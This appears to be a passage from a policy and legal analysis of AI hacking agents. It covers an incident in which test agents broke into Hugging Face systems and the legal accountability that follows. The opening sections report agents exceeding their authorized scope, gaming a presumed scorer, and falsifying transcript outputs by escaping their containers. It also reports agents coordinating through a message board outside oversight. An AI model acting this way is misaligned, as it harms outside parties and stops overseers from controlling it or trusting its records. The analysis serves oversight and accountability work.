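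The inquiry also covered a limited period. Fortune reports that OpenAI asked the team to look only at July 7 to 13. The team's own report gives June 26 as the agreed start, but nearly all its material dates from July 7 or later. On July 6, after agents had taken over the package server, OpenAI replaced it with one that did not contain the old messages. OpenAI reports that it preserved the old server's storage, but the outside team saw only one transcript from before the change.

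Matching records linked OpenAI and Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, and it had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

### Why the agents attacked, and who approved it

The two reports agree on most events, but not on whether the agents mainly wanted the test's answers, as OpenAI believes, or information about its scorer. Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents study 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring software and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. About 60 were motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 by solutions or records.

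The agents were interested in the scorer because they misunderstood it. Their early cheat let them generate the flag, the hidden string that proves success, for any task. But they concluded from a published paper on the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they broke into another company to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

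The outside team's account of the agents' motives is better supported than OpenAI's because it is based on counts of what individual agents wrote. But an AI model did the counting, and the team had no time to inspect the classifications closely. The team also acknowledges that the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's transcript either for the solution or for clues about the scorer. OpenAI has better evidence about how the behavior arose, because it could search its training records and the outside team could not.

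The board also contained many approvals, but none came from a person. Agents assigned work to each other and announced holds and vetoes. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. Another acted on a message because it carried a digital signature, apparently without checking the signature. Of the 100 agents in the motive study, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labor. In a state operation, investigators searching for approvals could find hundreds of entries like these. Only people with the power to approve should be able to add entries to the authorization record, and any instruction that one agent gives another should be marked as an agent message.

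### Records that the agents falsified

Because the agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts, they looked for ways to change them. In the most advanced technique, an agent broke out of its container, the closed environment in which its commands ran, into the machine around it. It then paused the process that carried out its commands and put an imitation in its place. After that, the transcript recorded the command the agent appeared to give, while the machine ran something else. In one trial, an agent gave a command to print the word REAL and then wait, but the output in the transcript was SPOOFTEST, returned immediately.

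Wijk and colleagues found false outputs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the set. All were small, obvious tests, and the same transcripts showed the steps that prepared them. The team could not rule out having missed larger falsifications. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. These reports are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI keeps other logs besides the transcripts it shared, or was referring only to attempts to erase earlier entries. Wijk and colleagues also found no successful erasure.

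How far investigators could trust a record depended on where it was kept. Some agents edited logs inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those elsewhere. The false outputs still reached the transcripts because they came from a machine that the agent controlled. If a separate device had recorded network traffic, investigators could have checked the outputs against it, at least for commands that used the network. The message board is a less certain record because agents had gained administrator access to the systems running the package server by July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

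### What stated reasoning can prove

The agents were surprisingly open in their written reasoning. Many noted that the attack was outside their task and then explained why they would join it anyway. A search of the transcripts found no agent that had manipulated its reasoning to fool the scorer, although agents took great trouble to falsify their actions. The outside team suggests that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, an agency that penalizes an agent in training for what it writes could teach it to stop writing such reasoning down.

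The open reasoning a model writes before an action may omit or misstate what produced the action. It can also be too terse to follow, and Wijk and colleagues marked several passages whose meaning they could not determine.

Stated reasoning is better evidence of what an agent had noticed than of why it acted. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure, which shows that at least one of the agents had noticed the limit. If the mail-server agent had written something similar about the console, the officer could show that it had noticed the instruction and acted against it anyway.

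Investigators can test an agent's stated reason with restart experiments like Anthropic's, but they need the exact model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model that did most of the damage, so the outside team could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the best available test of motive. An agency could avoid this problem by keeping a sealed copy that investigators may run on an isolated machine.

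Even with the right model, a rerun may not reproduce the act, because a model can respond differently to the same situation. If an agent takes a forbidden step in one run out of 20 on average, there is a 36 percent chance that none of 20 reruns will include it. Failing to reproduce the step would therefore not prove that the agent never took it. Investigators would also find it hard to recreate a situation in which 1,200 agents were answering each other.

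### Tamper-proof logs, outside storage and named people

Most proposals start by protecting the log. In August, Just Security called for "detailed, timely, and tamper-proof logging" of any AI systems used in the new American program under which private firms hack foreign criminal groups. It also called for senior officials to certify each system before use and for stricter reporting of operations that exceed their scope.

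A common way to protect a log is to give each entry a short fingerprint, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Altering an entry later changes its fingerprint and every one after it. A hacking unit could send its latest fingerprint every hour to an office outside its chain of command, such as an inspector general's. The office would learn nothing about the operation from the 64-character fingerprint, but could later use it to check whether the unit had since changed any entries made up to that hour.

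This method detects changes to an entry, but it can't ensure that the original was true. It would protect the false output SPOOFTEST as well as a real one. It also can't restore a log that the unit has deleted, so the outside office needs a full copy. The agency could encrypt that copy so that opening it takes one key from the unit and another from the office. The archive's record of targets and exploits would attract foreign spies, but splitting the keys reduces that danger, and an agency that keeps its own logs already has an archive worth stealing. Secrecy at home is therefore a reason to limit who can open the log, but only a weak argument against keeping one.

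Tying each session to a named person would help establish who was responsible for an agent's actions. OpenAI had given many of its test environments the same credential for the package server, so the credential could not distinguish one agent from another. The agents had a similar problem on their message board, where anyone could post under any name. After one accidentally impersonated another, they began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 of them had posted keys for this by July 13. A state operation could start each session with the responsible officer's own credential and give every copy of the agent a separate identity linked to that credential. The agency would also need to limit how many agents each officer runs, because the link would be of little value if one officer were responsible for hundreds.

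A log is useful only if someone reads it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On July 5, responders found an unauthorized user and signs that someone had taken administrator control of the package server, yet hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for its response did not understand at the time why the message board mattered. It now has AI monitors read agents' reasoning and alert staff, and claims that this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. OpenAI makes this claim in hindsight, having missed the signs itself, but the amount of incriminating reasoning in the transcripts makes it plausible.

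The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log agent incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. The terms of METR's own work at OpenAI limited its independence. OpenAI set the dates, could remove non-public information, and allowed the team to publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted companies to allow the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety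 Board has to a plane wreck.

### The Pentagon's rule on models and versions

The Pentagon already requires part of the fourth record, though for a different purpose. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved an instruction on software that took effect on September 8, 2026. MeriTalk reports that software teams must keep a record of the "models, versions, and significant datasets" they use to generate or test software. The record goes into a package of evidence about the software, much like the component lists that suppliers already provide. Developers remain accountable for code that AI writes, and people must review AI-generated changes to functions that matter for security or safety. Designated officials must be able to audit and monitor the use of any outside AI service.

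These duties apply to building software. If programmers used an AI model to write the gateway that confines the mail-server agent, the rule would require them to record which model they used. As MeriTalk describes it, the rule does not require anyone to record which model was running inside the agent when it opened the console, or what settings it had. The rule also requires review of AI-generated scripts before they join a codebase, but this does not clearly cover scripts that an agent writes and runs during an operation. The instruction exempts some classified and intelligence code from certain requirements, so it may affect hacking tools even less.

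Extending the rule to operations would be fairly simple. The officer would record the model, version, settings and tools when the session starts, and again after any change. All of this exists before launch, so recording it adds nothing an adversary could detect.

### Covert tools that leave few traces

Stealth creates a harder conflict than secrecy because it can prevent a record from existing. According to Help Net Security, the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents are meant to report back as little as possible and hide the transmissions they cannot avoid, as well as delete themselves. This makes sense for a covert tool, since any message can give it away and any trace it leaves can help the other side's investigators, as Stuxnet's record of its own route helped Symantec.

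The Army could keep the order, the exact model and its settings at home, where the agent's self-deletion would not affect them. The commands and the reasoning are produced only on the victim's network. A list of 5,000 commands at 200 bytes each takes up one megabyte, which an agent could encrypt and send in a single burst. At about four characters a token, the 73 million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy could amount to 290 megabytes of reasoning. A covert agent might therefore be able to send home its commands, but probably not its reasoning.

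Even the list of commands may never leave an air-gapped network. ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are also meant to copy themselves onto other devices, so the Army might not know how many had been running. If one shut down a water utility on its way to a target, the remaining evidence would be on the utility's machines. Hugging Face and OpenAI could compare what they had found, but the Army could hardly ask the utility for its logs.

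An approving official could settle part of this conflict before launch by stating in the order which records the agent must send back. For example, the order might let the agent map a network without transmitting, but require it to send its list of commands, and confirm that the list had arrived, before disabling anything. If it could not get a message out, it would have to leave the target alone. The Army would have to give up some operations under this rule, including most of those on air-gapped networks. If it still wanted to run an operation on such a network, a script would leave better evidence than an agent, because the Army would keep a copy of every instruction the script could carry out.

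## Immunity and responsibility when an agent exceeds its authorization

A complete log could show that the mail-server agent opened the hosting provider's console and that nobody had told it to. An inquiry would still have to decide who, if anyone, was legally responsible. Suppose the agent also used the console to log in to the hospital's records server, which runs on the same machine, to look for passwords that might open the company's mail. It then restarted the machine, which took the patient records offline for twenty minutes.

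### Why state hackers need legal cover

Government hackers enter computers without the owner's consent, which is a crime in most countries. Without immunity, an officer who copied the four mailboxes could face prosecution at home, perhaps under a later government, and the trading company could sue. Immunity protects a person or body from criminal or civil liability for authorized acts. Because it usually doesn't cover acts beyond the authorization, it also gives the officer a personal reason to stay within scope.

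A legislature can protect state hackers by making their acts lawful or by giving them personal immunity for acts that remain unlawful. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Immunity from Civil Liability* (2019) says that conduct with statutory authority is usually not a tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue). Personal immunity offers less protection, because an outsider who helped could still be liable.

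Neither kind of protection binds a foreign court. An American grand jury charged six Russian officers over NotPetya regardless of what Russian law permitted, and the hospital's country could likewise charge the officer in this example. The American, British and Australian provisions below concern domestic liability.

### The American exception

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, is the main American law against hacking. Under subsection (f), the section "does not prohibit any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency or of an American intelligence agency. An older manual from the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section describes such activities as outside the law's coverage. Because the exception covers activities, it protects an agency's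 staff only while they are carrying out a lawfully authorized activity.

The subsection does not name the armed forces. The National Security Agency belongs to the Pentagon but is also an intelligence agency, so the exception covers its spying. Cyber Command needs another basis for disrupting an enemy's network. It relies partly on section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which directs the secretary of defense to conduct cyber operations "when appropriately authorized to do so". Government lawyers also recognize a principle, often called public authority, under which a broadly worded criminal law does not apply to officials who are lawfully doing their duty. In a 2010 memorandum on killing an American citizen abroad, the Justice Department applied that principle to a murder statute. By the same reasoning, a soldier who disables an enemy server under a valid order commits no computer crime.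 This defense also depends on the order, so it offers the military little protection for an act that the order forbids.

If the mail-server agency were American, the first dispute would be over whether "activity" in the exception means each intrusion or the whole operation. The phrase "lawfully authorized" fits the first reading better, under which each intrusion needs authorization. The order put the hospital off limits, so the exception probably does not apply to the login or the restart. If "activity" meant the whole operation, the exception would cover both because they happened during an authorized operation, but permission to copy four mailboxes would then excuse almost any intrusion that followed.

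Losing the exception would not by itself make the officer guilty, because each offense has its own mental element. Taking information is a crime if the person "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", meaning without the permission of whoever controls the computer. The officer intended to enter the mail server, not the hospital's system. A prosecutor might have a stronger case under another offense, which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and thereby causes damage and loss. It requires intent only for the access, so the damage can be accidental. Damage includes any impairment to the availability of data, which fits the outage well.

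The prosecutor could then argue that the officer's intended intrusion into the mail server was the access and that the hospital's outage was the result. The officer would reply that the government had authorized that intrusion, so it cannot be the crime. One weakness in that reply is that the agent reached the mail server by a route the order forbade. No court appears to have decided such a case. A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five if the officer was reckless and the outage could have impaired a patient's care.

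Section 1030 contains no good-faith defense. An officer's honest belief that the agent would stay within the order would still be evidence that the officer did not intend the hospital entry. The officer could no longer rely on that belief after seeing the agent in the hospital's records and letting it continue.

### Section 7 of Britain's Intelligence Services Act

Section 7 of the British *Intelligence Services Act 1994* protects a person from criminal and civil liability in the United Kingdom for an act done outside the British Islands if the Secretary of State has signed an authorization for it. The protection can cover anyone, unless the authorization is limited to particular people, but its purpose must be a function of the Secret Intelligence Service or of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The statute solves part of the American problem with the armed forces by defining GCHQ to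 include any military unit that the minister assigns to help it.

The authorization can be much broader than the mail-server order. It may cover a particular act, a described kind of act or all "acts undertaken in the course of an operation". In its report for 2017, IPCO, the office of Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, also described section 7 as covering either a specific act or a range of activities. A warrant under section 5 of the same act, by contrast, authorizes specified action against specified property.

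If the minister authorized the whole operation against the trading company, UK protection might well cover the agent's entry into the hospital's systems, because the agent made it in the course of that operation. If the minister also put other customers' systems off limits, the entry would not be covered. A careful order therefore exposes the officer to more liability than a vague one. This gives an agency that uses unpredictable software a reason to ask for vague orders, even though careful ones protect the hospital better.

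The act limits how vague a minister can reasonably be. Before signing, the minister must be satisfied that arrangements are in place to prevent anything beyond what is necessary and to keep the likely consequences reasonable. A minister who knew that the agent had opened the console without asking in six of 300 practice runs would have difficulty claiming to be satisfied of this. But the officer's immunity comes from the signature, so it would presumably survive a poor decision by the minister unless a court set the authorization aside.

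Belief matters in section 7 mainly when a computer turns out to be in Britain. The act can still count as foreign if somebody believed at the time that the property was abroad, or if it is done before the end of the fifth working day after the property's presence in Britain first appears to "a member of the Intelligence Service or of GCHQ". An AI agent is not a member of either, so if it worked out that a server was in Manchester and told nobody, the time limit would not start. It is also hard to say who believed a server was abroad if no person at GCHQ had heard of it. Ministers could fix this with a condition that the agent must report any evidence of a British location and stop.

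### Australia's test of proper performance

Australia's Criminal Code protects the staff and agents of its foreign-intelligence agencies from civil and criminal liability for computer-related acts done in the proper performance of the agency's functions. "Agents" here are people who act for an agency, not software. Staff and agents of the Australian Signals Directorate, which hacks foreign systems, are protected only if they also reasonably believe that their conduct is likely to have its effect outside Australia, so a mistake about the location need not remove the protection.

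An Australian officer could argue that launching an agent to collect foreign intelligence was a proper performance of the Directorate's functions, and that the agent's later choice does not change this. The hospital's lawyers could reply that nothing the minister has forbidden is proper. Both arguments are reasonable, but the officer is probably in a better position than under the American text, because "proper performance" describes the officer's own conduct, whereas the American phrase "lawfully authorized activity" describes what happened.

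| Provision | Who has protection | What it turns on | Where belief matters | Hospital entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American exception | Law enforcement and intelligence agencies, for authorized activity | Lawful authorization | No express role | Probably outside |
| British section 7 | Anyone whose act the minister has authorized | The terms of the authorization | Location | Outside the order as written; perhaps inside an operation-wide one |
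| Australian immunity | Staff and agents of named intelligence agencies | Proper performance of a function | Location | Open to argument |

An honest belief that the agent would obey its instructions is not enough by itself under any of the three laws. The legislatures provided for mistakes about where a computer is, but not for mistakes about what a tool will do.

### Whether the entry was the operator's act

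The officer started the agent but did not choose the hospital. The law has older examples of harm caused by devices after the people who set them have left, such as mines and booby traps. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) compare these with autonomous hacking and examine when a civilian who hacks for one side in a war takes a direct part in the fighting and so loses protection from attack. Under the usual test, the harm must follow in one causal step from the civilian's act, or the act must be an integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation that causes the harm.

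Someone who lays a mine meets the test, even if it goes off much later, because that person has already fixed what will set it off. Saito and colleagues are troubled by the case of a civilian who configures a team of AI agents and leaves, after which the agents make the later decisions. Many steps then separate the launch from the harm, and there are no other people whose conduct the law could examine. The test therefore groups the civilian with weapons researchers, whose contribution counts as indirect. The paper traces the difference to how much of the decision-making a person fixes at launch, which it calls "goal-specification granularity". An order to use one exploit against one address fixes nearly everything, while an order to "get the company's mail" fixes little.

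This reasoning does not excuse the officer. The test for civilians in war is deliberately strict because a civilian who fails it can be killed, and it leaves out contributions without which the harm would not have happened. Ordinary criminal and civil liability generally depends on causation and then on fault, and the officer clearly helped cause the hospital entry. Happe and colleagues compare this to the position of an employer, who remains responsible for the foreseeable acts of those who act on the employer's behalf. On that comparison, nobody can shift all the responsibility to the developer if the model has no hidden malicious instructions.

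The officer's fault then depends mostly on what was foreseeable. Before July 2026, an officer could more plausibly have claimed surprise that an agent would break into an outsider's system to finish a task. The Hugging Face intrusion and AISI's tests have since made the general risk public knowledge. The officer may still not have foreseen that this hospital would be affected, but launching the agent without a barrier around it would be much harder to defend.

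### Command responsibility

A commander who fails to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes can be guilty of them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, applies to a military commander who knew of the crimes or should have known in the circumstances. Malik and colleagues warn against extending this liability to every commander who knows what an AI system can do. They cite the case of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, in which the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard. Under that tribunal's statute, which was narrower than Article 28, the commander must have had information that gave notice of the offenses. An agent working at machine speed may do its harm before it produces any such information.

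Before the question of knowledge arises, command responsibility requires a subordinate's crime, and software cannot commit one. If the officer had no guilty mind, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Malik and colleagues propose asking instead whether the commander knew or should have known the category of acts the system would carry out. This would be a sensible reform, but it would change the doctrine by substituting a machine's acts for a soldier's crimes. The doctrine also concerns war crimes and other international crimes, so a short peacetime outage would almost certainly fall outside it.

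Suppose, though, that the agency was at war and the agent's act would have been a war crime if a person had chosen it. The commander had read the test report in which the agent opened the console without asking in 2 percent of runs. The Blaškić judgment also held that a commander who orders an act from which a crime follows is liable only if aware of a substantial likelihood of the crime, not merely of some risk. Two percent is far below that threshold, but over 100 launches the chance of at least one such breach is about 87 percent. A commander could therefore approve each launch without expecting a breach and still expect one to occur over the 100 launches. Criminal law deals poorly with this because it mostly judges one decision at a time.

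Under American military law, neglect can be enough for dereliction of duty, so a commander who ignored the test report could be punished without proof of a war crime. The offense would be the commander's own failure to act on the report, rather than the agent's choice to enter the hospital.

### Civil liability and the hospital's bill

The hospital cares more about recovering its costs than about establishing guilt. Civil liability does not usually require intent, and a court could ask whether a careful agency would have run this agent without a gateway. Getting the case to court is harder. In the United States, section 1030 lets a victim sue a violator when the intrusion impaired or could have impaired medical care, if the victim sues within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The section covers a foreign server only if its use affects American commerce or communications,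 which is doubtful for a local hospital's records. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the main statute that permits suits against the American government for its employees' wrongs, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

In Britain, section 7 would block the hospital's claim wherever it blocked a prosecution. The immunity that protects the officer from personal liability would therefore also leave the hospital to cover its own losses. A legislature could instead protect the employee and make the agency pay. Private contractors have different defenses, especially when they act on a government's instructions.

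### State responsibility

In international law, the question of state responsibility comes before that of individual responsibility. The usual reference is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organ counts as the conduct of the state. Under Article 7, this holds when the organ acts in its official capacity, "even if it exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions".

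The hacking agency is an organ of the state, and running the agent is its official work, so the hospital entry is the state's act even though the order forbade it. Nayak and colleagues argue that attribution under Article 4 does not depend on whether a human or a machine performed the step. This counters an objection a state might raise, that Article 7 concerns disobedient officials and not unpredictable software. They and Malik and colleagues both reject the use of Article 8, which covers private groups that a state directs or controls. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice set a demanding standard of control for such groups, under which even financing, organizing and equipping a group, choosing its targets and planning its operation did not suffice. Applying that standard to the state's own software would let a government escape responsibility because it had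 controlled its agent badly.

A state is responsible only if the act is attributable to it and also breaks an international obligation. States disagree about whether a brief intrusion does. France regards some unauthorized entries into its systems as breaches of sovereignty, while Britain has denied that sovereignty is a separate rule that hacking can break. The state could also plead force majeure, an irresistible or unforeseen event that made compliance impossible. But under the Articles, a state cannot rely on that plea if it caused the situation or assumed the risk of it, and releasing an agent with a known tendency to exceed its authorization looks very much like assuming the risk.

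Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause that would make a state responsible for autonomous cyber systems whether or not a person approved each target. The clause makes an exception if the system had scored above a threshold for human control and the harm came from an action outside its programmed parameters. By their own scoring, hardly any system would qualify, and none they studied would where the targets were wholly civilian. The exception is still a step backward in principle. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for an officer who disobeys orders, so it should not have a better defense when its software exceeds its programmed parameters.

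### The accountability gap

Even when the state is responsible, many people want to know who did wrong. According to one argument, AI agents leave an accountability gap because it is fair to blame a person for a harm only if the person intended it, knew of it or was careless about it. The minister signed a proper order, the lawyer approved the agent after good test results, and the officer gave the agreed instruction. The agent chose the hospital, but punishing it makes no sense. On this view, the hospital has suffered a wrong for which nobody is to blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of this argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

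Governments answer that there is no gap because people remain responsible. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, must answer for whether forces use an AI tool lawfully. One advantage of this answer is that people who know in advance that they will be held responsible for an agent's mistakes have a reason to ask for better tests and tighter barriers. Officers already answer for units they cannot watch at all times. But the statement does not cover how to divide responsibility between the operator and the chain of command, which would be the whole dispute in the mail-server case. The officer would point to the minister's order and the lawyer's approval, and the minister would point to the exclusion that the agent had ignored.

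Critics reply that responsibility without knowledge or control is either unfair or empty. To illustrate the unfairness, Happe and colleagues describe a developer who builds a hacking agent with the best available safeguards. Somebody later installs a stronger AI model, which gets around them in an unforeseeable way. Blaming the developer would mean holding them accountable for harm they had neither the knowledge nor the means to prevent when they built the agent. It would be similarly unfair to blame an officer whose agent changed overnight through an update. Responsibility is empty when, for example, a general accepts it in full at a press conference and nothing follows.

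Happe and colleagues discuss the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed moral responsibility, which by default makes everyone who contributed to a harm fully responsible, whatever they intended. That suits the long chain of people behind an agent, and it puts pressure on each of them. But it does not distinguish among them, so an inquiry needs another way to decide which of the minister, the lawyer, the officer and the engineers should lose their jobs.

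The dispute is easier to manage if blame for the harm is separated from blame for earlier decisions and from the duty to put things right. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for choosing the hospital, but somebody may deserve blame for launching the wrong version, skipping the tests or ignoring an alert, all ordinary human failures that records can establish. The remaining gap is narrower than the argument suggests, because it covers only harm that occurs after everyone has taken reasonable care. The law already tolerates such a gap when a well-made shell misfires. The gap grows, however, if agencies can show reasonable care merely by following a process that everyone knows lets some agents exceed their authorization.

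The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 shows that a state can discipline officials and pay compensation even when nobody goes to prison. The CIA had misidentified the building, and the strike killed three people. The CIA imposed modest sanctions, dismissing one officer and reprimanding six, and the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

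### War torts

The law professor Rebecca Crootof would make that kind of payment a legal duty. In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, she argued that such a weapon could do something that looks like a war crime without any person acting intentionally or recklessly, so nobody could be convicted. She proposed "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state would be responsible without proof of an individual's guilt. She compared this to the industrial revolution, when modern tort law developed in response to machinery injuries that criminal law handled badly. In later work she extended the idea to lawful acts of war that harm civilians, so that a victim would not need to prove a violation.

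Nayak and colleagues accept Crootof's diagnosis and want to apply it to hacking. It fits the wartime version of the hospital case well. The hospital would have to show that the state's agent caused the outage and how much the outage cost, but it would not have to find a guilty officer. The state would have a financial reason to test its agents, and since payment would not depend on blame, there would be less temptation to blame a junior officer.

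Payments are a limited deterrent because a rich state might treat them as a fee for using risky agents. Nayak and colleagues would therefore keep individual prosecutions available alongside state responsibility. It is also unclear who would hear the claims, since states have not created a court for war torts and few seem eager to fund one that would examine their secret operations.

Most state hacking happens outside war, so a compensation claim that requires an armed conflict would not help a hospital whose records went down because an agency restarted its machine while spying on a company's mail. Extending such claims to peacetime would mean compensating victims of espionage, which states do not usually admit to. The hospital would first have to learn who had restarted its machine. An agency could pay through an intermediary without admitting anything, but it has little reason to offer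 if it believes nobody will trace the restart.

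## Contractors that build or run AI hacking tools

The hospital would have trouble suing the government, but it might do better suing a private company that ran the agent. Government contractors have some protection from lawsuits, though less than the government itself. How much protection they have depends on what the company did and how closely it followed the government's instructions, and both are harder to determine when an AI agent is involved.

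### Selling a model, building a tool and running an operation

A company can sell the AI model that does the reasoning, build the hacking tool around a model, or run the operation with its own staff. Some companies may do all three.

| Role | Who controls the agent | What binds the company |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a model | The agency sets the goal and limits; the developer has shaped how the model behaves and may control updates | The contract and the general law on defective products |
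| Building a tool | The builder designs the barriers and stopping rules; the agency's operator launches and supervises | The contract's specifications, and the agency's tests and legal review where these apply |
| Conducting the operation | The company's staff launch and supervise the agent under a government order | The order and the contract, with anti-hacking law for anything outside them |

The Pentagon is buying models on a large scale. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to Just Security. The agreements would allow the companies' models to run on classified systems, including top-secret ones. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see requests, refuse them and replace the model, but it may be unable to do any of this when the model runs on a classified network.

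Private firms have long sold the government hacking capabilities and access to systems, according to *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. The contractor that wins the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE project would also be a supplier if soldiers launched the tool. The market is growing, although Defense One (2026) found that contractors were still asking where offense ends and defense begins.

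Conducting the operation is contractors' newest role, at least as open policy. In *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another think tank, IST's Nick Leiserson describes the change as an instruction to companies to "do the operations yourself".

AI agents blur the line between building a hacking tool and conducting an operation with it. A script's author has made all their decisions by the time an officer launches it, but an agent's builder also decides how the agent responds when its approved route is blocked, and that choice shapes the operation weeks later. For example, a builder who never saw the mail-server order would still have helped determine whether the agent tried the hosting provider's console.

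### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

A court might reject a supplier's account of its role. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells the spyware Pegasus to governments. WhatsApp sued it in 2019 after attackers used WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 phones. NSO claimed the immunity that foreign governments have in American courts, and a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2021 because NSO is a private company.

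NSO also argued that its clients operated Pegasus. WhatsApp's lawyers used testimony from NSO's own staff to argue that a client did little more than enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. In December 2024 the judge found NSO liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In May 2025 a jury awarded about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut this to about $4 million and barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

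A client that sets a goal and lets the software choose the method has handed over much of the operation. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier starts to look like the operator. The NSO case is a less reliable guide for American contractors, because NSO's clients were foreign and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exception for authorized government activity covers only American agencies.

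### The memorandum of August 12, 2026

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) contains the full terms, apart from a classified annex, of a program that lets vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups. The Department of Homeland Security's National Coordination Center manages the program. Two executive directors, one from Homeland Security and one from the Justice Department, must review every proposed operation and give the company written approval and direction before it acts.

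The text is somewhat inconsistent about who does the hacking. Most of it describes companies conducting operations under government control, but one clause lets the directors approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments". On a narrow reading of that clause, officials would carry out the operations and companies would only help.

Companies may propose operations. They can make commercial agreements with other businesses, which pass them information about threats, and with federal, state and local agencies. A company could therefore have a financial interest in a target it proposes.

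The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) points out that the memorandum does not settle whether a more senior official may approve one. Targets must be foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime and are neither part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials assume that a group meets this test unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Under this wording, a gang that works for Russian intelligence only part of the time could still be a target, although CSIS reads the memorandum as forbidding action against any state-associated group.

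A company must immediately notify the center if it discovers an imminent attack on critical infrastructure in the United States, or comes to believe that an approved operation may cause death, serious injury or an armed attack. It must also disclose its commercial agreements and keep the center fully informed of its operations.

After a breach, the company must stop the operation, limit how much of the collected information it keeps and shares (called minimization) and immediately notify the center, which informs the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples all concern Americans or computers in the United States, but they are only examples. Entering a foreign hospital's records outside the approved limits would trigger the same duty, though nobody would have to tell the hospital. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its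 contract, but the memorandum does not set any of that money aside for victims.

The duty to stop begins when the company "discovers" the breach. If an agent records that it has entered a hospital's server and carries on, and no employee reads the entry until morning, the company could claim that it discovered the breach only then. The operating procedures could prevent this by treating the company as knowing whatever its agent records, which would give companies a strong reason to monitor their agents.

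The memorandum never mentions AI. Its only reference to automation is an instruction to the center to streamline parts of the program, which probably means paperwork. Just Security notes that nothing in the memorandum prohibits AI agents.

The definitions are also hard to apply to agents. A surveillance operation may include temporary disruption if it is essential to getting in and nobody intends it to affect the usability of systems. An effects operation is any activity that results in disruption, regardless of intent. Suppose a fraud gang, instead of the trading company, rented the mail server, and a company's agent restarted the shared machine to reach it. The twenty-minute outage could fall under either definition, and a company with approval only for surveillance would argue that it was surveillance.

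The directors had 60 days, until October 11, to establish operating procedures, and they cannot approve any operation that does not comply with them. As of October 15, the administration was still moving to staff the program's leadership and had not resolved how to pay or protect companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*). No procedures or operations under the program are publicly known. The directors must report to the White House on the program by February 8, 2027.

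### Eight safeguards for AI agents

Just Security proposed eight safeguards that the procedures should include if AI agents take part. The memorandum contains measures similar to some of them.

| Proposed safeguard | What the memorandum has |
|---|---|
| Tests of each AI system in realistic, secure cyber ranges before use | A requirement that companies have proven skill, but no tests of their tools |
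| Senior officials certify that the system is fit and political leaders that it is appropriate, with notice to committees of Congress either way | Approval of each operation, but not of the system |
| Real-time monitoring during testing and use | Reports from the company |
| Built-in means for operators to intervene, constrain or shut down the system, with training | A duty to stop after discovering a breach |
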